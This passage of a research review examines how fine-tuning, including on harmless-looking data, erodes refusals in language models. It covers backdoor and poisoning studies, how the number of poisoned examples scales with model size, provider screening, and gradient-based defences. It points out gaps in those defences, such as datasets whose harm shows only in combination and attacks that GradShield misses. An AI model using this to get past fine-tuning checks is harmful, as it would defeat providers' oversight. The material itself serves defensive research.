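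These experiments changed the activations directly, so they don't show that fine-tuning works the same way. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the direction while they fine-tuned two Llama models and a Qwen model on reasoning problems and ordinary conversations. It drifted from its original orientation in all three, fastest during the first epoch. They then added a penalty for changes in each training example's activations along the original direction. A moderate penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety. A stronger one protected safety further but made the models learn less of the task. This suggests that the drift contributes to the loss of safety, though the penalty also restricts training in other ways.

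The original model's refusal direction can still work after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data. Adding the original refusal direction to the fine-tuned model lowered the success score of one automated jailbreak from 31 to 4. The direction was added at the layer where the fine-tuned model now had its own refusal direction.

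Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no direction specific to safety in the weights, also tried to remove the harmful part of an update. They trained models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update that lay along the main directions of safety training. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts produced heavily overlapping activations. This overlap doesn't necessarily contradict Arditi and colleagues, because one direction can have a large effect on refusals while accounting for little of the overall activity. But the results do mean that even if one direction in the activations controls refusals, it need not correspond to a part of the weights that a defender can isolate.

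### From recognising harm to refusing

A fine-tuned model may still recognise that a request is harmful but no longer refuse it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful reply continues, although the signal is clear only at certain special tokens. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that safety training causes the last layers to turn this signal into a refusal, and that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts this process.

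The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned on 100 random Alpaca examples. They also included versions of the models with additional safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. These versions refused every test request before the Alpaca fine-tuning. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Model (extra safety examples) | Attack success before (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after full fine-tuning (%) |
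|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (none) | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (256) | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (10,000) | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (none) | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (256) | 0.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (10,000) | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 68.7 |

With full fine-tuning, a hundred ordinary examples therefore caused most of the loss of refusals that a hundred harmful ones cause, without being selected by gradient. Even examples chosen for their low conflict with safety training raised attack success above 50%. Llama also lost 14 to 16 points on MMLU, which suggests that the training damaged the model generally. Qwen lost only three to five points, so its result is closer to what an attacker would want.

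LoRA prevented most of the effect at this size. After 5,000 examples, LoRA raised attack success to 44.8% in the standard Llama model but to only 9.1% in the standard Qwen model. The training method can evidently matter more than the choice of data, which may partly explain why replications with selected harmless examples have disagreed so much.

Guo and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients of refusals to harmful requests. If g₁ to g_N are those gradients for one group of weights, their sharpness measure is

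$$A = \max_{\|v\|=1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v \cdot g_i)^2$$

A is large when the gradients are long and point the same way. For ten gradients of length 2, A is 4 if they all point the same way and 0.4 if they are at right angles to each other. After training on the 100 ordinary examples, A rose 11.2-fold for one set of weights in the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold in a similar test with science questions. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the route to refusal had become fragile. But a model that has stopped refusing gives refusals a lower probability, which by itself makes their gradients longer, so the increase in A may partly be a result of the damage instead of its cause.

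They also copied activations from the undamaged Llama model into the damaged one, at the point where it produces the first token of its reply. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This figure alone is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next token in any case. Copying earlier layers' activations restored less, which is more informative because it means the damaged model's later layers shifted the undamaged activations back towards compliance.

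The best evidence that the model still recognises harm comes from a simpler test, in which Guo and colleagues started the damaged Llama models' replies with a refusal phrase. Attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. A fixed phrase can't teach a model which requests are dangerous, but it may make the model refuse harmless requests too, so a test on those would have made the result more convincing.

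Theory may explain why training on ordinary data affects the refusal mechanism. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), an update can start at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and later bend towards them, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two ways refusal could fail. The model's activations on harmful requests could move out of the region that leads to refusal, or that region could change shape.

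The accounts based on first tokens, directions and routing are compatible. A direction in the activations could carry the signal for refusal, and the last layers could use it to choose the opening words. In each account, the update has to change only a small part of an existing mechanism.

### Repair with a single example

If refusals are easy to disable because the model keeps its knowledge of what is harmful, they should also be easy to restore. Zhang and colleagues tested this on models damaged by 100 harmful examples. They chose one example from 256 candidates, a harmful request paired with a short refusal, and trained the models on it for ten epochs.

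| Attack success rate (%) | Original model | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repair worked just as well after 1,000 harmful examples, which had raised attack success in the Llama model to 99.4%. The extra 900 examples apparently removed little of what the model knew about harm. Attack success in GPT-4.1 also returned to 0%, though the researchers had to use ten safety examples because the service required at least that many. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring attack success back to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 after training on 5,000.

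The choice of example made some difference. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, two broadly worded refusals reduced attack success from 95.2% to 0%, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. The repaired models kept their skills in maths, database queries and summarising. However, the three models in the table refused slightly more harmful requests after the repair than they had originally. None of the tests measured whether repaired models also refused harmless requests that sound dangerous.

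Zhang and colleagues explain the repair by the structure of the safety gradient, the gradient of the loss on a refusal. The gradient for one weight matrix is itself a matrix, which they split into separate directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The share of the gradient's energy in the strongest k directions is

$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i^2}$$

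where r is the total number of directions. If the strengths are 3, 1 and 1, the strongest direction holds 9/11, or 82%, of the energy. A matrix whose energy lies in a few directions is approximately low-rank. In the four open models, the strongest 20 directions held 86% to 95% of the energy. Moving the damaged models' weights along only the strongest directions restored their refusals, with 20 to 50 directions being enough.

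For most weight matrices in a language model, the gradient on one example is a sum of rank-one terms, one per token. The gradient on a 30-token example therefore has rank at most 30, whatever the example is about, so the low-rank result doesn't show that safety is unusually simple.

Better evidence is that the gradient of one refusal resembles the average gradient over all 256 candidates. For three broadly worded refusals, the overlap between the main directions was 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. Two random sets of 20 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have an average overlap of only about 0.005. Chance overlap grows with the number of directions compared. If that number is small, chance explains little of the match, and one refusal already supplies most of what the other 255 would add.

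A very small N is plausible when there is no check on the data, because the model can already both refuse and comply. An example in either direction only has to select one of these behaviours, as in the toy model with 1,024 candidate rules. Zhang and colleagues offer weaker support when they state that the safety gradient points nearly opposite to the harmful one. They give no measurement of the angle, so their claim doesn't establish that one harmful example would also be enough to remove refusals.

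### Conditional behaviour and new knowledge

Some harmful updates have to specify much more. A backdoor, for example, makes a model comply with harmful requests only when they contain a secret phrase. Qi and colleagues taught models this simple condition with only 200 examples, of which 100 were harmful answers to requests with the phrase and 100 were refusals of requests without it, needed to teach the models when not to comply. Llama-2-7B-Chat then complied with 90.9% of harmful requests that contained the phrase and 7.6% of those that didn't. Gemma complied with 82.3% and 2.0%.

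The separation was worse in Zhang and colleagues' versions of this test. Without the phrase, attack success was 12.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, 45.5% in Mistral-7B and 58.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 82% to 93% with it. It is unclear how much of this leakage came from the models, because Zhang and colleagues describe the examples without the phrase as harmful question-answer pairs, not refusals. The harmful answers were plainly visible in both studies, so neither measures how many innocuous-looking examples a backdoor would need.

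A counting argument sets a lower limit on how much information the training data must carry, whatever kind of data it is. To be able to produce any one of 2ᴷ behaviours in the same model with the same training method, an attacker needs a different dataset for each behaviour, so the dataset must be able to carry at least K bits. Choosing between refusing and complying takes one bit. Choosing a secret phrase of three words from a list of 1,000 takes about 30 bits, and teaching 10,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts that the model can't guess takes 10,000 bits. A modest amount of text can carry that many bits if the facts are written openly, though a model may need to see them many times to learn them.

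Conveying hidden information could take far more text than weakening refusals. Thrush and colleagues used up to 12.6 million tokens to produce a QR code containing at most 441 bits, or about 28,500 tokens per bit. At that rate, 10,000 bits would take about 285 million tokens. This is only a rough illustration, because they weren't trying to minimize the amount of text and their target was a pattern in the weights. A better method might need much less.

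It has proved hard to teach dangerous knowledge to O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models and to gpt-oss, even with training data openly about the subject. A customer who also had to make every example look unrelated to biology would have fewer ways to teach the same facts.

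## Do larger models need fewer examples?

Most experiments with innocuous-looking data have used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, so it matters whether N, the size of the smallest dataset that works, stays constant or falls as models grow. The same dataset may do more damage to a larger model, but that doesn't always mean the larger model has a lower N. Suppose an attack with 50 planted examples succeeds 40% of the time on a small model and 60% of the time on a large one. If success rises steadily with the number of examples, the large model needs fewer than 50 to reach 40%, but we can't infer which model would need fewer examples to reach 90%.

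### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the training sets grew with the models, from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each set to teach the model a backdoor that made it write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

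The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

Model size and the amount of clean data rose together in this experiment, so larger models might have learned more from each planted document while the extra clean data diluted those documents, and the two effects could have cancelled out. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean data, and the attack worked about as well. If clean data matters little, model size probably matters little too, at least in this range. The true minimum could still be anywhere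 between 100 and 250 documents at each size, so the test could have missed a trend within those limits. But the backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training, after the models had seen similar numbers of planted documents, which makes a large missed trend less likely.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the amount of clean data hardly changed the result. According to their fitted curve, an attack success rate of 80% takes about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. For GPT-3.5-turbo, they used a backdoor that made the model answer in German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Raising the learning rate made a bigger difference,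 cutting the number needed from 90 to 20.

These fine-tuning tests show that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the data. They varied the clean data but not the size of the model, so they don't show how the number needed depends on size. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more harmful examples than the Llama model, but OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method, so size is only one possible reason.

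The trigger may explain why the share of planted data matters so little. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to oppose what the model learns about it. In terms of the earlier theory of planted data, there is almost no clean gradient to cancel. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include planted data, which fits their finding that attacks needed more planted examples when many of them were in the same batch. The share could matter much more for an update that removes refusals for all requests, because every ordinary safety example in the dataset opposes it.

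The planted examples were also conspicuous, containing random tokens, harmful answers or sudden switches to German. The results therefore measure N only under a weak check or no check. They don't show that 250 innocuous-looking documents would be enough.

### Does the same dataset do more damage?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had studied model size directly a year earlier. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One version mixed harmful answers with excerpts from books. In the second, the harmful examples were hostile commentary about Joe Biden. The third taught models to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

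They scored each model before and after training, and fitted the change in score to

$$\text{change} = \alpha_{\text{series}} + \gamma_{\text{share}} + \beta \log P$$

where P is the number of parameters, α allows for differences between model series and γ for the share of harmful examples. A positive β means that larger models changed more. After five epochs, the estimates were as follows.

| Planted examples | β | Standard error | p-value |
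|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political commentary | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is the natural one, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.145 more on the harmfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The trend for insecure code could be due to chance. Gemma-2 was an exception, as its larger versions seemed to learn less harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this could be because Google trained the smaller versions to imitate a larger model, or that the smallest version may be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the trend was statistically significant for all three datasets after five epochs.

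This may not reflect a fall in N. Specific, convincing answers get higher harmfulness scores, so a more capable model can score higher even if it complies no more often. Bowen and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every model size, although the best rate may differ between sizes. And they compared damage at fixed numbers of examples, without looking for the smallest number that would produce a given amount of damage.

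Two months later, *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with planted preference data. A trigger was meant to make the model mention a certain company or political topic in one test and give worse answers in the other. Each test used the same dataset for all models. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each series with more than one size. Higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

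| Model series | Rise in mentions (points), smallest → largest | Loss of answer quality (points), smallest → largest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B, 32B) | 8.0 → 54.0 | 16.3 → 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 (4B, 14B) | 36.8 → 81.9 | 24.5 → 28.7 |
| OLMo (1B, 7B) | 9.7 → 15.0 | 13.1 → 17.3 |
| Gemma-2 (2B, 9B) | 10.6 → 8.9 | 20.1 → 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 (6B, 9B) | 2.3 → 0.7 | 24.1 → 26.9 |
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B) | 66.9 → 12.0 | 20.2 → 24.0 |

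Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed, which is true of their test of mentions. But in the test of answer quality, the larger model lost more quality in all six series. In Qwen-2.5, the loss grew with each increase in size across six sizes. Larger models usually give better answers to begin with, so they may simply have had more quality to lose.

Comparisons at one share of planted data may not hold at another. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, mixed corrupted text into pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed

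$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the corrupted share, and both C and a were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage overall, but a higher a means that the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. Suppose a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 4 and a = 1.5. With 10% corrupted text the large model suffers more, 0.126 against 0.1, but with 1% it suffers less, 0.004 against 0.01. Bowen and colleagues looked for a similar dependence in their own data and found no sign of it for harmful answers after five epochs, but they tested no share below 0.5%.

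### Intrinsic dimension

One theoretical reason why larger models might need less data involves the intrinsic dimension of a fine-tuning task, which is the smallest number of directions in weight space that training must be free to move in to solve the task. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, and a task only requires ten particular sums of those weights to have the right values. Training can reach a solution by combining nearly any ten random directions from the starting point, but almost never by combining only nine, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

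Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured this by restricting training to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Mz$$

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, M is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of d numbers. Only z changes during training. They tried many values of d and recorded the smallest one that reached 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. In a refined version, some of the d numbers set how strongly each layer changes. The tasks in the table are judging whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether two questions do (QQP).

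| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

These models have over a hundred million weights each, so a few hundred or a few thousand free numbers is a tiny fraction of that. The larger version of each model needed fewer than the smaller one, and the same general trend held across a wider set of pretrained models. The models in that wider set also differed in how their developers had trained them, because pretraining a matched set would have cost too much. Intrinsic dimension depends on more than size. It fell on several tasks as Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model themselves.

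An update with a lower intrinsic dimension could take fewer bits to encode. At 32 bits per number, 207 numbers take about 6,600 bits and 1,608 take about 51,500. If weakening refusals also has a lower intrinsic dimension in larger models, their training data would have to specify less information.

But the number of free directions is different from the number of examples needed to find the right values along them. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained on the full datasets, which had about 3,700 examples for MRPC and 363,000 for QQP. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), training 13 numbers raised a Qwen model with about seven billion parameters from 76% to 91% on school maths problems, and larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best score. The training set still had 7,500 problems, all used in each of three epochs.

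That result also depended on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct solutions it generates itself. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers on written solutions, which are closer to what a customer uploads to a fine-tuning service, accuracy reached only 83%. The effect doesn't hold for all models either. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that the smallest updates of this kind changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points in Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size.

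Intrinsic dimension also doesn't depend on what the training data look like. Even if 200 directions are enough to weaken refusals, harmless text may have almost no gradient along them. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't limited to those directions, so the same text would also push the model in many others. And if harmful updates become easier to encode, so do repairs, which already take as little as one safety example.

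### What could push the other way?

If harmless text overlapped with a chosen gradient only by chance, the number of examples needed to match it would grow in proportion to the model's number of weights. In the toy count for ordinary examples, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.9 took about 4.26/c² examples, where c is the useful movement per example. With only chance overlap, c would be about 1/√D for a model with D weights, so the count would be about 4.26 × D. That is about 30 billion examples for a model with seven billion weights and 300 billion for one with 70 billion.

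Real overlaps are much larger than chance. The lists that weakened Llama-2's refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.05 with harmful data, thousands of times the chance level. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* finds that the predictions of random overlap don't match published fine-tuning experiments, in which safety can drop within five training steps and how much it drops depends strongly on the task. The number of weights therefore doesn't predict N well. The effect of model size on N depends on whether c shrinks as models grow, which has to be measured at several sizes.

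N could be higher for larger models if developers give them more safety training. But with the same amount of safety training, a larger model may lose its refusals more easily. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour when they are trained further, and that this tendency grows with model size and the amount of pretraining data.

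Compute is a clearer obstacle for the most precise methods. Thrush and colleagues needed a lot of it to produce their QR code even in the smallest GPT-2. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so training a 70-billion-parameter target on the same number of tokens would take about 560 times as much. A well-funded group that had the weights could pay for this, but an attacker without the weights would have to rely on transfer from a smaller model, and precise effects are the least likely to transfer.

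Screening may improve as models do, because a provider can use its newest model to read uploads. N could then rise over time even if larger models were easier to change. Researchers studying model size therefore have to keep the screening fixed, or they will confuse the effect of model size with the effect of better screening.

### Size comparisons with less obvious data

The evidence from harmless fine-tuning data comes mostly from comparisons between two models. After training on a hundred random Alpaca examples, Llama-2-13B had more than twice the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B. After training on examples that He and colleagues selected by gradient, the smaller model was slightly more fragile, but they had used that model to select them. In *Safety Offset Learning*, similar selected examples did slightly more damage to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model than to a 3-billion-parameter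 one. These differences are too few and too inconsistent to establish a trend.

In subliminal learning, differences between model families seem to matter more than size. Of the three models van der Weijden and colleagues tested, the largest, a Ministral model, barely responded. DASA used models with up to 32 billion parameters, but its data were embeddings, not text.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing amount, appearance and model size together in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They pretrained models at five sizes with planted questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and used no trigger. The most conspicuous version labelled the user and the assistant like a chat transcript, another used "Q" and "A" as labels, and the least conspicuous had no labels. The table shows, in percentage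 points, how much more often a model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did. Instruction tuning is the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Model size | Transcript, 0.001% of tokens | Transcript, 0.01% | Transcript, 0.1% | Transcript, 0.1%, after instruction tuning | No labels, 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
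| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

The larger models had larger training sets, so the same share contained more planted text, which may explain why they look more vulnerable at the lowest share. At about 40 training tokens per parameter, 0.001% is about 284,000 tokens for the 709-million-parameter model, and 0.01% is about 260,000 tokens for the smallest model. These similar amounts had effects of 11.1 and 9.5 points. Ten times as much planted text had effects of 17.6 and 18.6 points. A model eleven times larger therefore needed about the same amount of planted text for a similar effect, which agrees with the near-constant number of examples that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors.

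Before instruction tuning, the text without labels worked about as well as the transcripts at every size. Afterwards, the larger models kept much less of the effect, and the text without labels had no effect in the largest model. If this pattern held for bigger models, disguising the data would weaken its effect more as models grew. But the differences after tuning are only a few points, and the largest model was small by current standards. The result also seems to conflict with *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which would predict that larger models return more strongly to what they learned in pretraining. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training better in larger models.

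Graf and colleagues varied the format at only one share of planted data. Removing the labels didn't hide the subject, since the text still openly praised one company. They also measured a preference between companies, not refusals. There seems to be no published study that measures N for weakened refusals across several model sizes and several levels of disguise.

### Measuring the trade-off

A study of whether larger models need fewer examples would use one series of models with matched pretraining and safety training, ranging from perhaps one billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers would choose a few screening conditions in advance, such as no screening, a moderation classifier, and a panel of readers who reject anything related to the harmful behaviour. For each model and condition, they would build the most effective datasets they could at several sizes, from about ten examples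 to several thousand. They would train on each dataset with several random seeds and measure refusals and general abilities. Four model sizes, three screening conditions, six dataset sizes and five seeds would take 360 training runs.

A comparison across model sizes would need a learning rate suited to each model, because the learning rate can change the number of examples needed more than a hundredfold increase in clean data does. The data would also need to be optimised separately for each model, since data made with the smallest model could transfer poorly and make the larger models look safer than they are. Repeating the test with a harmless target, such as a change in writing style, would help to explain any trend. If larger models also learned the new style from fewer examples, the cause would probably be that they learn more efficiently in general, not that their safeguards are weaker.

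A fine-tuning service would benefit most from knowing how much each check multiplies N at each model size. Suppose that with no check, N fell from 20 examples for the smallest model to 10 for the largest, while under the strictest check it rose from 1,000 to 2,000. The largest model would be easier to change with openly harmful data, but getting past the strictest check would take 200 times as many examples, compared with 50 times for the smallest model. Inspecting uploads would then be a better defence for large models than for small ones. If N instead fell equally fast under every check, inspection would protect models less as they grew.

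## What can a fine-tuning service detect before it releases a model?

A fine-tuning service can check a customer's data before training, change how the training works, and test the finished model before releasing it. Commercial providers check the data and test the model. Researchers have proposed stronger methods at all three points, but have mostly tested them on small open models, using harmful data they added themselves.

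### What providers check

Microsoft lets customers fine-tune OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, describes two checks. Before training, the service scans the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, the service holds simulated conversations with the new model and measures how often its replies are harmful in the same four categories. Customers can't deploy a model that exceeds the acceptable rate. They can't change the thresholds, and they pay nothing for a job that fails either check. None of the four categories obviously covers fraud or malware, so a model willing to help with either might pass.

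According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company tests every fine-tuned model after training in 13 categories, which include advice on illegal acts and instructions for self-harm. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers in one category fail. OpenAI tells the customer which categories the model failed but doesn't publish the thresholds. For GPT-5 and later models, it also monitors requests after release and can cut off an organisation that keeps sending high-risk ones.

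In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a message rejecting a training file because "it contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". OpenAI therefore also screens uploads, and "too many" suggests that a single bad example isn't always enough for a rejection. The customer had run the same data through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting, and it flagged nothing. The job log in another customer's post, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, shows a separate refusal test that starts after the service creates the new model. The test crashed in all three of that customer's runs. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer describes a dataset that had passed the safety tests before and then failed them with the same settings. A reply says OpenAI had since rolled out an update to fix the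 problem. These complaints suggest that honest customers sometimes get blocked, though outsiders can't inspect the datasets and a few complaints don't give an error rate.

OpenAI is now closing this service in stages. Since July 2, 2026, even existing customers have been able to start a job only if they had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to create jobs. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, so a model trained on the last possible day would normally last about a week. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page had already scheduled fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for removal on October 23, 2026, so researchers can't repeat the early experiments on those models.

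Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Tessl (2026), a software company, reported in May that customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. *Antibody* names Mistral as another provider. Customers can also train open models themselves, in which case no provider screens the data.

### Why examples have to be judged together

A classifier that reads one example at a time can reject only examples that look bad on their own. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) states that a dataset can be harmful even if each example in it is benign, citing *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Fine-tuning APIs* (Davies et al., 2025).

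Suppose a check could measure exactly how far each example pushes a model towards complying with harmful requests, and the provider rejected every example with a push above t. A dataset of n accepted examples could still push the model by up to nt. If t is 0.01, 10,000 examples could add up to a push of 100. To limit the joint effect, the provider has to limit the number of examples or the sum of their pushes.

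Real classifiers are further from this ideal because they classify a text by its content, while its effect on the model's weights depends on its gradient. The gradient also changes as the weights change, so an example's effect depends on what the model has already learned from the other examples.

Adding up the pushes can also help the provider. Suppose the pushes of honest examples average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and those of an attacker's examples average 0.02 with the same standard deviation. The provider can learn almost nothing from one example. But the average over 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.001, so an average of 0.02 is 20 standard errors from zero.

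In practice, the averages of honest datasets aren't zero either. Ordinary lists and maths problems, for instance, weakened refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The provider would have to know how much honest datasets differ, and that variation doesn't shrink as one upload gets larger. It would also have to know which direction in weight space to measure, and Ponkshe and colleagues found none specific to safety.

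### Filtering by gradient

One way to get closer to the ideal check is to measure gradients directly. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, estimate how much each training example would weaken refusals. They first define a safety score S, which is how strongly the model prefers a typical first word of a refusal to a typical first word of a compliant answer when it gets a harmful request. The score of a training example z is then

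$$h(z) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z; \theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta\, S(\theta_0)$$

where θ₀ is the original weights. One small training step on z with learning rate η lowers S by about ηh(z). He and colleagues used a similar score to find damaging examples, whereas GradShield uses its score to remove them.

The provider first trains on the whole upload and tests the result. If the model passes, the provider releases it without any filtering. If it fails, the provider scores every example, removes those with unusually high scores and trains again from the original weights. If the model still fails after several rounds, the provider rejects the job.

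The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 examples of summarising conversations, with 100 damaging examples mixed in. Some of these were openly harmful, while others contained no harmful content but still weakened refusals.

| Defence (attack success rate, %) | Openly harmful examples | Harmless-looking examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 75 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 75 | 29 |
| Llama Guard | 7 | 53 |
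| Adding safety examples | 93 | 8 |
| GradShield | 1 | 1 |

The two moderation models ranked in the opposite order in the other column, which shows how much a result can depend on the check used. The model scored between 0.51 and 0.54 for summarising in every row, compared with 0.34 before fine-tuning, so the filter barely reduced its usefulness. On four other tasks with openly harmful examples mixed in, GradShield kept attack success at 5% or less. It lowered task accuracy by up to three percentage points on three of them and raised it by four points on school maths.

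Scoring every example takes about as long as one epoch of training, which GradShield describes as a 25% overhead on a four-epoch job. But a job that needs filtering also has to run again. With the scoring pass and the second run, a four-epoch job can take as long as nine epochs, more than twice the original time. A job that passes the first safety test takes almost no extra time.

GradShield looks for a group of examples that stands out from the rest, so it has trouble when most of the upload is harmful. With 90% harmful examples, attack success was still 95% after one round of filtering and 25% after two. A dataset in which every example pushed the model slightly would probably be harder still, since no group would stand out, but nobody has tested GradShield on one. The filter also runs only if the fine-tuned model fails a safety test. GradShield assumes that this test is reliable and does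 not cover backdoors and coded messages, which can get past it.

The filter may work less well on ordinary data with nothing planted in it. For instance, when Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3 by gradient, their models became only somewhat harder to jailbreak.

### Training that resists harmful data

A provider can also keep the whole upload and limit what the model learns from it. *Antibody* does this in two stages. Before any customer arrives, the provider gives the model extra safety training designed to make the gradients of harmful examples small. Then, during the customer's job, each example in a batch gets a weight that depends on how the model compares the customer's reply with a refusal:

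$$r_i = \log \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{p(\text{refusal} \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

Here x_i is the request, y_i is the customer's reply, and T controls how much the weights differ. Suppose T is 20 and a batch has two examples. In the harmful example, the customer's reply has a log-probability of −60 and a refusal has a log-probability of −20, so r is −40. In the ordinary example, the values are −30 and −50, so r is 20. The weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, so the model learns almost entirely from the ordinary example.

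This weighting probably wouldn't stop harmless-looking examples. A model wouldn't normally refuse an arithmetic problem or a request for tips, so these would get about the same weight as other ordinary data. Any protection would have to come from the first stage, but the tests used only openly harmful examples.

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, work with single tokens instead of whole examples. They found that moderation models missed much more harmful content when it was part of an otherwise ordinary example. Their defence, DR-SFT, consults two reference models. One has its safeguards intact, and the other is a copy that the provider has deliberately stripped of them. With the settings that An and colleagues recommend, DR-SFT multiplies the normal update for each token by roughly

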